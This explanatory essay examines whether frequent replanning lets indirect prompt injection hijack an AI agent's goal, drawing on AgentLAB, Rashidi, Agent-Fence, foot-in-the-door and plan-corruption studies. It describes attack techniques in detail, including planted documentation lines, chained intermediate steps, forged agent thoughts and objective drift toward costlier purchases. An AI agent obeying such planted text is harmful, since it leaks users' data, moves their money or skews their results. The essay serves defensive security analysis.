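# How Frequent Replanning Lets Injected Content Hijack an AI Agent's Goal

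## How agents rebuild their subgoals and how injected text reaches them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in a loop. The model reads the text in front of it and picks an action, ordinary software carries out the action, and the result comes back as more text for the model to read. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit. The actions are calls to tools, which are functions that a developer has connected to the model, such as a web search, a mailbox, a command line or a payment service. A tool can return a single number, an error message or the full text of a stranger's web page.

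The model's context is all the text it reads before deciding its next step. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, a record of earlier steps and the tool outputs so far. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) identify a weakness in many applications, which put trusted instructions and third-party data into the same natural-language text with no reliable way to keep the two apart.

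The goal is what the user asked for. Subgoals are the intermediate aims the agent sets itself to reach it, and a plan puts them in order. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper written mostly at NVIDIA, defines a step as a triple $e = (a, I, O)$ of an action, its inputs and its outputs. A plan is a sequence of steps $(e_1, \ldots, e_T)$ or, more generally, a directed graph of them. For the request "summarize the most recent email from Alice and draft a reply", the three steps are to fetch the email, summarise it and draft the reply. The choice and order of the actions are the control flow, and the values passed into them (which email, which address) are the data flow. The paper keeps the plan separate from the policy, a set of rules about which actions and information flows the agent may use during the task.

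### Three rates of re-derivation

A user normally states the goal once, and the agent has to work out the subgoals. The agent's designer has to decide how often the agent re-derives those subgoals from the current context, a process also called replanning.

Some agents rebuild their subgoals at every step. In ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues published in 2022, the model alternates between writing a short thought and taking an action, and it sees all the earlier results when it writes each thought. It doesn't need a standing plan because it draws the next subgoal from its latest reading of those results. BabyAGI, a small program that Yohei Nakajima released in 2023, keeps an explicit task list but revises it constantly. One call to the model carries out the first task on the list, another creates new tasks based on the result, and a third reorders the list. The overall objective goes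 into these calls unchanged, but everything below it can be revised after each result.

Other agents replan only after a trigger, such as an error, a missing file or a refused action. Xiang and colleagues propose such an architecture. An orchestrator writes a plan and a policy, a second component approves them, an executor turns the plan into concrete actions, and an enforcer blocks any action that the policy forbids. A response from the outside world or a refusal from the enforcer may then lead the orchestrator to revise the plan.

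Some agents never replan. They write the whole plan from the user's request before reading any outside content, then execute it unchanged. CaMeL, a defence against planted instructions, works this way.

Let $g$ be the user's goal, $o_1, \ldots, o_t$ the tool outputs up to step $t$, and $F$ the model's planning function. An agent that replans at every step uses the plan $p_t = F(g, o_1, \ldots, o_t)$. A triggered agent does the same when the trigger fires and otherwise keeps $p_{t-1}$. An agent with a fixed plan uses $p = F(g)$ throughout. Outsiders can write some of the tool outputs, but a fixed plan doesn't depend on them, so text injected there can't change it.

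### The retired billing endpoint

Outside text can be dangerous, but an agent sometimes needs it to plan. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a data-analysis agent to pull last week's sales from the billing API (an interface through which programs request data from each other) and plot the trend. The agent plans to request the invoices from the endpoint, or API address, that it knows. The provider has replaced that endpoint, so the server returns the status code HTTP 410, "Gone". To finish the job, the agent must look up the current documentation, switch to the new address and change the code that reads the reply, because the new endpoint may return its data in a different form.

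The original plan was sound when the agent made it, but it has become stale because the world, or what the agent knows about it, has changed. An agent that isn't allowed to revise its plan can only repeat the failing call.

A designer could write the detour into the plan from the start, telling the agent to read the documentation if the call fails. Xiang and colleagues grant that such branches help with a few foreseeable failures, but they see two difficulties. First, nobody can list every runtime error in advance. In their second example, an agent is told to run a program's tests and fix whatever fails, and each repair changes what the next failure looks like. Second, outside signals decide which branch the agent takes, so an attacker who controls a signal can steer the agent without adding any step to the plan. It is hard to dispute that some real tasks need replanning, but Xiang and colleagues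 argue from scenarios and give no measurements of how often they do.

Xiang and colleagues' example has no attacker. Suppose, though, that someone who can edit the documentation page has added a line that reads like the migration notes around it and presents exporting the customer list to an outside server as one more step in the move to the new endpoint. The agent has just hit an error and opened the page to work out a new plan. The same tool output contains both the new address and the planted line. Discarding the page would leave the agent with an outdated plan, but planning from it would let the attacker influence the new one.

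Forbidding the agent to follow instructions found in tool outputs doesn't help much either, because it needs some of them, such as "Send requests to the new address." Xiang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a developer asks a coding assistant to investigate a bug report that contains commands for reproducing the bug. Running the commands looks like part of the job, but may also run the attacker's code. They point out that human programmers fall for the same thing. They call the general problem a "security paradox," in which the outside information that makes replanning worthwhile can also shape the plan and the policy, so the system needs a way to tell benign revisions from malicious ones.

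### Prompt injection and goal hijacking

Two terms from the research literature describe what has happened to the billing agent. Perez and Ribeiro introduced the first, goal hijacking, in *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), which studied simple applications that joined a developer's instructions to whatever the user typed. In their tests, an attacker typed text directly into the application to turn it from its original purpose to a new one, printing a chosen phrase. For agents, the term is used more broadly to mean getting an agent to pursue an aim that its user did not set.

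Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the other route, indirect prompt injection, in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). The attacker plants instructions in content that the application is likely to retrieve, without interacting with the application directly. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, extends the definition to cover the tools a model uses as well as its data, and notes that the attack may need no input from the user. Injection can lead to hijacking, but many injections fail, and an agent can read one and carry on with its task.

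In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit best known for ranking software security risks, published a top ten for agents, with "Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01) as the first entry. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates it with EchoLeak, an exploit in which hidden text caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak data. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, explains that agents take text as a statement of intent, so "a small planted instruction can flip the entire plan". In the slides' variant of EchoLeak, an attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction into a company, and an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the thread. The assistant reads the thread and, instead of summarising it, compiles earlier messages and attachments to send outside, even though the employee has clicked on nothing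 suspicious.

### Four effects on the task

"Hijack" suggests that the agent abandons its user, as the email assistant does. Planted text can also have less obvious effects, and a defensive check that catches one effect may miss another. The billing agent can illustrate four of the less obvious ones.

The planted text may replace the task. The agent then stops working on the sales chart and does something else. The user at least has a chance of noticing, because no chart arrives.

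Injected text may add a task. The agent finds the new endpoint and draws the chart correctly, but also exports the customer list. Because the user gets the chart he asked for, anyone who judged the agent only by its finished work would find nothing wrong.

Injected text may shift the agent's objective. The agent still reports on sales, but to a standard someone else has set. For instance, it might add a recommendation for the billing company's premium plan to the report. Khodayari and colleagues found a real example on 540 pages of a single site, where the text presents the page as the authority on its topic, instructs models to trust no other source and asks for prominent citation. A model that complied would still answer its user's question, but it would weight the evidence in the site's favour.

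The planted text may also contain no instruction, only a false statement of fact. The documentation page could give an address under the attacker's control as the new endpoint, or the wrong currency for the amounts. The agent still pursues the user's goal, but its subgoals are wrong because they rely on false information. Researchers who study this form on its own call it agent data injection. An example from Xiang and colleagues shows how closely it can resemble ordinary work. A user asks an agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a certain shop, the agent looks up the price online, and planted content leads it to a higher price. A policy that checks only who receives the money would allow the payment.

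These categories can overlap. An instruction to "first register the account at this address" adds a task and falsely implies that registration is necessary.

### How common injections are on the open web

Attackers, pranksters and site owners who resent being scraped already put such text on public websites. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers looked for known injection phrases, had the Gemini model classify the candidates, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections they found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number aimed to steal data and others to delete files, and both kinds showed little sophistication. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026,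 but Google gave no absolute rate, so outsiders can't tell how common these injections are.

In the same week, Sewani presented ten cases from live sites in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the security company Forcepoint. They include a complete PayPal transaction for $5,000, a command to delete a directory and an attempt to obtain secret access keys. The cases show that such pages exist but little about how common they are, because they were hand-picked by a company that sells protection against them. Sewani also takes the repeated wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

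Khodayari and colleagues measured how common injections are on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for 3,963 indicator phrases, validated the matches in groups and by hand, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections, often in technical headers that human visitors don't see. Comments and other user posts accounted for under 2%. As Sewani noticed, the wording recurs, and 54 templates cover 95% of the cases. But this is weak evidence of organised crime, because the most common template is just a request for random numbers, and some others have high counts because a single site repeated them across hundreds of pages.

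The same study tested whether models follow the planted instruction by having 13 models each summarise 100 pages in four formats. The researchers read all 5,200 results. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% of runs on HTML, where the markup shows that the text is hidden. Small models reached 8% on plain text. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

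For an agent like the one in the billing example, these figures probably understate the risk. The models in this test only summarised a page, with no tools and no plan to revise. Common Crawl leaves out mailboxes, internal documents and most social media, so it excludes attacks like EchoLeak, which came by email. A targeted attacker also puts text where a particular agent will look rather than scattering it across the web at random. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections attempt a direct override of the task, but they found them by searching for phrases typical of overrides and similar attacks. A false price or a false endpoint contains no such phrase, so this search would miss it.

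### More openings, or plans left in force

The experiments have to test whether re-deriving subgoals more often gives an attacker more openings. A simple calculation shows why it might. Suppose planted text has a 1% chance of getting into the plan each time an agent plans with that text in its context. An agent that plans once has a 1% risk, while one that replans at each of twenty steps has a risk of $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. A single planted page can be enough for this, because a tool output usually stays in the context after the agent has read it, and the agent can consider it again at every later step.

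The calculation assumes that the twenty occasions are independent, but they surely aren't. A model that has passed over a line nine times will probably pass over it a tenth time, which lowers the true figure. An attacker who spreads their influence over several tool outputs, as in the attacks collected in the AgentLAB benchmark, may raise it. How the risk grows with the number of planning steps therefore has to be measured. Evaluating a given rate of replanning requires two measurements: the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker's aim is carried out, and the utility, which is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes. An agent that refuses to read anything would have an attack success rate of zero, but it couldn't retrieve sales figures from an endpoint that has moved.

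An agent that seldom replans has the opposite problem, because it can keep following a bad plan. The plan may be stale, like the one that keeps calling the dead endpoint, or it may be corrupt. If the billing agent replans only once, after the error, and the planted export gets into the new plan, the agent will carry out the export because nothing later in the task sends it back to the user's request. Planted text can also persist across tasks when an agent stores notes for later use. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and was still affecting its answers weeks later. Replanning often would remedy this, provided that the agent works from the user's own words and excludes the poisoned note.

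## Experiments on attacks spread over many steps

### How risk could grow with each reading

The 18% risk calculated earlier for an agent that replans twenty times is one case of a general formula. If an agent replans $n$ times with the same planted text in its context and adopts the text with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of at least one hijack is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each round independently has a $p$ = 5% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance of at least one hijack is 30% after 7 rounds and 64% after 20. At the opposite extreme, the model always reacts the same way to the same text, and the chance stays at 5% however often the agent replans.

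Both cases are illustrations, and real agents should fall between them because some planted texts work better than others. Let $q$ be the chance per round that a given text hijacks the agent in a given task, and let $p$ be the average of $q$ over all text-task pairs. The chance of a hijack after $n$ rounds is then $1-E[(1-q)^n]$, where $E$ is the average over those pairs. Because $(1-q)^n$ is a convex function of $q$, this chance is at least $p$ and at most the independent value. Suppose one text in ten works half the time and the other nine never work. The average is still 5%, but the risk reaches almost 10% after 7 rounds and barely rises after that, since nearly every text that can succeed has already done so.

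These limits hold only if $q$ stays the same throughout the task. An attacker who spreads text over several tool outputs may raise the risk above the value calculated for independent steps, while an agent may become harder to distract as it gets further into its task.

### Many-turn attacks in AgentLAB

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Stony Brook University, provides the most detailed measurements of such attacks. The group assembled 644 attack cases in 28 simulated environments, including office workspaces and a web shop, and ran them against agents built on six models. Several language models run each attack. A planner works out a strategy, an attacker writes the text and revises it in response to what the agent does, and a judge decides whether the attack has succeeded.

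In two of the benchmark's five attack types, the agent's own user is the attacker, so nothing is injected. The other three (objective drifting, task injection and memory poisoning) work through content the agent reads. Memory poisoning plants text in the notes an agent keeps for later.

Objective drifting shifts the standard by which the agent judges its options. The test agent shops online under instructions to keep the price down. The attacker can't change those instructions, but it controls product descriptions and search results, where it plants reasons to prioritize something else, such as quality, a brand or a company purchasing policy. In one example, the user wants a quick-drying men's T-shirt for under $70. Without the attack, the agent buys one for $13.71. When the attacker plants three lines in the search results and four on the product page, the agent pays $49.99 for a "Pro" version.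 A check that only enforced the $70 limit would allow this purchase.

Jiang and colleagues describe the drift as gradual, with each planted line looking harmless on its own. But the strategies they list in an appendix are blunter. Some lines pretend to update the user's preferences, and others directly countermand the instruction to be frugal. Some attacks may therefore have succeeded more because of one forceful line than because of slow accumulation.

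Task injection adds a second task to the user's own and disguises the switch between them. The attacker splits the second task into tool calls, then looks for intermediate steps that could lead to them from the user's request. If the user wants a calendar entry and the attacker wants an email sent, the first planted text gives the agent a reason to search the mailbox, which seems harmless. The search results contain the next planted text, which makes sending the email look like a natural consequence of the search. In a longer example, an agent asked only to read a web page ends up adding and removing a member of a Slack workspace, after the page, an email and a second website each supply part of an invented compliance procedure. Each planted text suggests a plausible next subgoal, so the method is well suited to attacking agents that draw their next subgoal from the latest result.

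For comparison, Jiang and colleagues tried a one-shot attack, in which a single message told the agent to put the attacker's task first. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Objective drifting | Task injection, one-shot | Task injection, many-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4% | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 2.08% | 21.5% |
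| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The many-turn attack succeeded much more often than the single message on four of the models and slightly more often on Gemini. Claude resisted both completely. On GPT-5.1, the many-turn attack succeeded about one time in five, though a test with only the single message would have suggested that the model was close to immune.

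GPT-5.1 was also vulnerable to objective drifting, which succeeded in 73.7% of cases, more than three times the rate for task injection. Gemini was more vulnerable to task injection than to objective drifting. A model's resistance to an added task evidently does not reliably predict whether planted text can shift its priorities.

Jiang and colleagues also report an overall attack success rate for each model, but it is less useful here because it combines attacks through injected content with attacks by users. Claude's overall rate of 28.9%, for instance, comes largely from a user-led attack that succeeded 73.3% of the time. GPT-5.1's overall rate is printed as 69.9%, but the five results behind it average 60.2%.

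### What an extra turn gives the attacker

Success also rises with the number of turns the attacker gets. The success rate of task injection against GPT-4o goes from 0% with no turns, when there is no attack, to about 80% with five. Against Qwen-3, it levels off near 90% by the third turn and is 93.1% with five. If the turns were independent, a rate of 90% after three would imply about 98% after five, so a small group of cases seems to resist the attack however often the attacker tries, as in the mixed case above.

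Each extra turn has the agent read the same words again, but it also adds planted text and lets the attacker see how the agent responded and adjust. The compounding formula alone therefore may not explain the GPT-4o curve.

The algorithm that Jiang and colleagues publish for task injection suggests a bigger problem, which is that the "turns" on the graph may be up to five fresh attempts at the same task, each with better text than the last. In the algorithm, a model writes the planted texts, and the agent runs the whole task with them in place. If the agent ignores the intermediate step, the attacking model rewrites the text meant to prompt it. If the agent takes that step but goes no further, the model rewrites the later text. The agent then runs the task again, for up to five rounds. If these rounds are the turns on the graph, the curve would describe the attacker's persistence more than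 the agent's replanning. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't explain how the rounds correspond to the turns. The attacker also saves successful texts as examples for writing later ones, so it improves from case to case.

Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two influences. They varied the number of optimisation steps, found that success rose more slowly with extra steps than with extra turns, and concluded that turns matter more. But if a turn already includes a new run with rewritten text, the comparison can't separate length from adaptation.

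Their attacker also sees every tool call the agent makes and the reasoning between calls. Someone who edits a public documentation page, like the one in the billing example, would normally see neither, though they could test the attack on their own copy of a popular agent.

The agent chooses its next action after each result, whether the attacker has one turn or five. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker with more turns succeeds more often, but it does not test whether the same agent would be safer if it replanned less often.

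*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports a curve with a similar shape. Attacks on an undefended GPT-5.1 agent succeeded in 89.7% of cases with at most two attack turns and in every case with five or more. This result adds little on this point because the attacker is the user, and because the long attacks are different test cases from the short ones, so differences between the cases may explain the ten-point rise.

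### Where in a task the planted text appears

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) kept the planted text the same and varied which tool's output contained it. Rashidi tested a ReAct agent on 20 small office scenarios, each solvable with a chain of three tools. He appended the text to the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool, and counted an attack as successful when the attacker's target, such as an email address or a file path, appeared in the arguments of one of the agent's actions.

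With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate fell steeply as the text moved deeper into the task.

| Position of the text | Trials that reached it (of 20) | Trials that followed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second tool | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third tool | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth tool | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth tool | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In most of the attacks that failed at later positions, the agent never reached the planted text, so this result does not necessarily contradict the idea that longer tasks are more dangerous. In one scenario, the user asks which meetings are scheduled for the week, and the planted text is in the contact list, the second tool in the chain. The agent checks the calendar, answers the question and stops. None of the scenarios needs a fourth or fifth tool, so an agent can reach those positions only by making unnecessary calls. In five combinations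 of scenario and position, a programming error kept the planted text out of the tool's output, and Rashidi also counts these as cases where the agent never saw it.

The trials in which the agent reached the injected text are more informative, though there are few of them. The agent followed the text in 67% of these trials at the first tool, 57% at the second and 29% at the third. Rashidi hypothesizes that a few ordinary results give the agent a firmer sense of its task, which makes a stray instruction easier to ignore. He acknowledges other explanations, including that the scenarios in which an agent gets as far as the third tool may differ from the rest. The decline could also be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the difference between the first tool (12 of 18) and the third (2 of 7).

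The compounding formula offers another explanation, but its match with the results is probably a coincidence. Text in the first tool's output stays in the context for every later decision, whereas text in the third tool's output may be there for only one. If the agent had a 2 in 7 chance of adopting the text at each decision, the formula would predict 29% for one decision, 49% for two and 64% for three, not far from the observed 29%, 57% and 67%. However, in the traces that Rashidi prints, the agent obeys straight after reading the text, and many of the runs are too short to contain three decisions.

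Rashidi also varied the cap on how many turns the agent could take, which comes closer to the question of replanning. The paper reports the results inconsistently. The abstract describes the success rate as stable across caps of 3, 5 and 7, but the figure summarising the study's design gives 10%, 65% and 65% and notes that the lowest cap blocks the attack. The results table gives 60%, 60% and 65% for text in the first tool's output, which matches both the counts in the running text (12, 12 and 13 successes out of 20) and a separate breakdown of the failures. The 10% is therefore almost certainly a mistake, and the abstract is right.

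We can learn little about replanning from this stability, though, because the agents usually finished within three steps. Raising the cap from 3 to 7 allowed them to plan more often, but they usually didn't need to. As Rashidi notes, the result can't be extended to tasks that need longer chains of tools.

Rashidi used the existing trials to estimate how often an attack would succeed if the attacker put the same text in every tool's output. Fifteen of the 20 scenarios were vulnerable in at least one position, so he estimates a success rate of 75%, compared with 60% for the first position alone. Poisoning more outputs would therefore raise the risk moderately, assuming that the agent doesn't react differently when it sees the same text several times. It might well do so, since repetition could make the text either more convincing or more suspicious.

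In another of his tests, Rashidi kept the text in the first position and changed only its wording. Success ranged from 25% for a plain instruction to 75% for one that assigned the agent a new role. He compared each version only with his original, authoritative wording and found no significant difference, but the difference between the plain and role versions is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.004 by Fisher's test). Better wording may also explain part of the many-turn advantage in the AgentLAB comparison, because its one-shot message is a fixed template, while its many-turn texts are tailored to each case.

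Rashidi's second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't follow the planted text at any position. In 9 of the 20 trials with text in the first tool's output, it called no tools, so it couldn't have read the text. In the other 11, it ignored the instruction, and only those trials count as resistance. An agent that avoids opening the calendar is also of little use as an assistant.

### Comparing agent architectures

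If frequent replanning is risky in itself, agents that run on the same model but plan differently should differ in how easily an attacker can hijack them. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues compared eight agent architectures, all running on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They turned 91 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, into short research tasks and applied 14 classes of attack gradually over a conversation. They counted a run as broken if its log showed, for example, an unauthorised tool call, obedience to a source with no authority to give orders, or a corrupted goal.

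The average break rate ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT. BabyAGI, which rewrites its task list after every result, had the third-highest rate at 0.45. Puppala and colleagues note that architectures with more structured control flow broke less often, which fits the suspicion that frequent replanning makes an agent easier to hijack.

But the architectures also differ in which tools they can access, how often they retry failed steps, how they delegate work, and how well they separate the planner's authority from that of memory and tools. Puppala and colleagues standardised what they could and deliberately kept the differences that belong to each framework, which makes sense for comparing whole designs but doesn't isolate the effect of replanning. A framework's name also doesn't indicate how often an agent replans. LangGraph did best in this comparison, where it appears as a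 fixed sequence of routing steps, but Rashidi used the same toolkit to build an agent that reconsiders after every result.

Puppala and colleagues ran two tests that are more relevant to replanning. In the first, they switched off planner retries in two of the agents, and the only effect they report is less exposure to "denial of wallet" attacks, which make an agent run up costs. In the second, they loosened the standard settings one at a time, for instance by allowing more retries or a wider range of tools. The average success rate of attacks on planning, which was 44%, changed by less than 10 percentage points. This is weak evidence that extra retries don't drive such hijacks, since repeating a failed step isn't the same as working out new subgoals.

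The results are also inconsistent, which makes the finer differences hard to trust. A tick in the vulnerability table is supposed to mean that an attack broke at least 30% of runs, and direct prompt injection has a tick for all eight architectures. Yet the reported average break rate for that class is under 20%.

None of these experiments varied how often an agent replans while keeping the planted text fixed. Such a test would give one model the same tasks and poisoned pages and change only whether it replans after every result, only after errors, or never. It would also need to record which runs reached the planted text, as Rashidi did, because an agent that replans less may also read less. The tasks would have to be long enough for the planning rule to matter, and some would have to make a fixed plan fail, so that the experiment could measure the benefits of replanning as well as the risks.

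### Repeated attempts against current models

The models in these experiments are no longer current, and developers have worked on the problem since. Most of the newer figures come from system cards, in which developers describe their pre-release tests of a model. Some of these tests give an attacker many attempts and record how often at least one succeeds. An attempt isn't the same as a planning round, and the attacker may change the text between attempts, but the results still show whether a small risk compounds as the formula predicts.

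Three sources give enough figures for a check. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reported results in February 2026 for Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a graphical interface without additional safeguards. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's models. The last column below is calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming that attempts are independent.

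| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

All four results lie between the two extremes of the simple model. For Opus 4.5, the first ten attempts are close to independent, but the next ninety add much less than the formula predicts because some cases are far harder to break than others. If an agent reread one unchanged text, the curve would probably be even flatter, since the attacker couldn't try anything different.

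The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded. In the graphical interface, extra safeguards only reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. They succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 43.9% against the weakest GPT-5.6 variant. Schneier points out that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

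However, the comparison comes from Anthropic's own system card, and other developers had published little comparable data. In a survey of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic showed how attackers' success grew over repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks. Google published no injection benchmark for its models, and Meta published one that did not cover repeated attempts. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included.

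Opus 5 also had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Small rates also add up over repeated attempts. If the 15 attempts behind the 2.0% figure were independent, each would have roughly a 0.13% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds would be about 24%. Results from the older models suggest that the real figure would be lower, but an agent that works for days may read many pages.

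The programmer Simon Willison (2026) makes a similar distinction. After about 6,000 public attempts to hijack an assistant failed, he accepted that training now makes these attacks much harder. But he still advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might get through. GPT-5.1's results in AgentLAB support his caution. The model almost never obeyed a single planted command, yet it changed its shopping priorities in nearly three out of four cases.

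## Attacks on the plans and notes an agent stores

An agent that rarely replans gives injected text fewer chances to enter its plan, but it has to store that plan between steps. Many agents also store their own reasoning, notes about the user and lists of recurring tasks. An agent tends to treat this stored material as its own earlier decisions, so an attacker who has added a step to it no longer needs the agent to trust a web page. The danger depends on what the agent stores, who can write to it and when the agent reads it again.

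### A harmless request before the harmful one

The thoughts a ReAct agent writes between actions stay in its context for every later step. Only the model writes them, but an outsider can influence them through the tool outputs the model reads.

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking ReAct Agents*, studied this influence with 510 attacks from an existing benchmark. In each attack, a tool output contains a request for a harmful action, such as transferring money. The researchers put a harmless request, such as a simple sum, before the harmful one. They called the method "foot in the door", after the psychological finding that people who agree to a small favour are more likely to agree to a larger one. Another model simulated the tools' replies, and an attack counted as successful if the agent called the harmful tool with the attacker's parameters.

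| Condition | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 30.3% | 70.5% | 57.5% | 9.3% |
| Sum requested first | 71.8% | 96.0% | 93.9% | 65.5% |
| Sum requested first, but the agent has no calculator | 49.3% | 78.9% | 59.0% | 40.5% |
| Harmful request alone, with a forged thought agreeing to it | 98.3% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 95.4% |

The researchers tried eight harmless requests, including setting a timer and checking the weather, and each raised the success rate on every model. Placing the harmless request before the harmful one, instead of after it, added about 13 percentage points on average. When the agent lacked the tool for the harmless request, the average success rate over eight such requests rose on Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini but fell slightly on both Llama models.

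These rates exclude runs in which the agent's output was unusable, and the share of usable runs differed between conditions. For Llama-3.1, 51% of runs were usable with the harmful request alone, compared with 89% when a harmless request came first. Counting unusable runs as failed attacks would therefore make the effect larger.

To find out why the method works, Nakash and colleagues wrote the agent's first thought themselves. When that thought said the agent would carry out the harmful request, the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 9.3% to 95.4%. They concluded that a ReAct agent judges whether an action is safe while it writes the thought, and seldom reconsiders afterwards. In some runs, the model expressed doubts in its thought and then acted anyway. A real attacker can't normally write the agent's thoughts, but the harmless request seems to make the model more likely to write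 a compliant thought itself.

The evidence that the harmless request contributes to this is less consistent. The harmful action followed in 93% of cases on average when a forged thought mentioned only the sum, and in 82% when the model wrote its own thought. But in separate data-theft attacks, the same kind of forged thought reduced Llama-3.1's rate from 91.5% to 65.0%.

A ReAct agent replans at every step, but it also reads its previous thought when choosing its next action. A thought such as "do the sum, then send the money" is a two-step plan, and replanning doesn't remove the second step if the agent treats that thought as settled.

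Nakash and colleagues also tried making the agent reconsider. Asking for self-reflection in the prompt changed little. A second model that looked for hesitation in the thoughts raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless examples, but it let through between 62% and 86% of the foot-in-the-door attacks. A stricter reviewer, which judged whether it was safe to proceed, cut the attacks' success rate to between 2.0% and 12.7%, but it also flagged 16% of the harmless thoughts. If those errors were independent, reviewing 20 harmless thoughts would have about a 97% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The researchers didn't test attacks designed to get past the reviewer, and all four agent models are now old.

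### Planted steps in a stored plan

An agent's written plan lasts longer than a single thought, and the agent deliberately consults it. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) corrupted the stored context of two web agents, running mainly on GPT-4o, in *Context manipulation attacks*. Browser-use has no separate planner, so its controller chooses each step using the user's goal and a record of the steps so far. Agent-E has a planner that divides the request into subtasks and passes them to a second component, which operates the browser. After each subtask, the planner rereads the plan, compares it with the progress so far and revises it if necessary.

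Normally, only the agent writes to this store. Patlan and colleagues list several ways an outsider might reach it, including unprotected files on the user's computer, a third-party cloud service and a compromised browser extension. An earlier injection could also lead the agent itself to save the attacker's text. In the experiments, the researchers changed the stored text directly and left the user's request, the web pages and the developer's instructions unchanged.

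They describe this as a weak attacker because it controls only one part of the context. That is debatable, since changing a running agent's plan usually requires a breach, whereas anyone can publish a web page. The experiments measure how an agent treats a corrupted plan, not how often an attacker would manage to corrupt one.

The attacks had three levels of sophistication, which the researchers compared on tasks where the attacker wanted private data:

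- A non-contextual injection adds a step unrelated to the user's task, such as sending the user's address to a website during a recipe search. It never worked against Agent-E in the first of two tests, because the planner compared the step with the user's request and rejected it. Browser-use has no such planner, and in the second test the attack succeeded 19% of the time.
- A task-aligned injection connects the step to the topic of the request. Agent-E leaked data in 35.6% of cases in the first test and 20.6% in the second, while Browser-use leaked it in 31%.
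- A context-chained injection adds intermediate steps that lead from the request to the attacker's aim. In the recipe example, the plan goes on to find restaurants that serve the dish, then looks up the user's address to find the nearest one, then sends the address to the attacker's site. This worked against Agent-E in 53.3% of cases in the first test and 46% in the second, and against Browser-use in 63%.

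The two tests used different tasks, which may explain the gap between Agent-E's rates. The first had 15 cases for each type of attack, and each case was run five times. The second used 45 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark of work on real websites. In that test, a model tailored the planted text to what the agent was doing.

A separate planner helped because it could check whether a step belonged in a plan for the user's request. A crude injected step fails that check, but each step in a chained plan follows reasonably from the one before, so the planner could have written it. The many-turn attacks in AgentLAB use tool outputs to introduce similar intermediate steps between the user's task and the attacker's goal. In Agent-E's case, the intermediate steps are already in the plan, and the agent has no sign that someone else wrote them.

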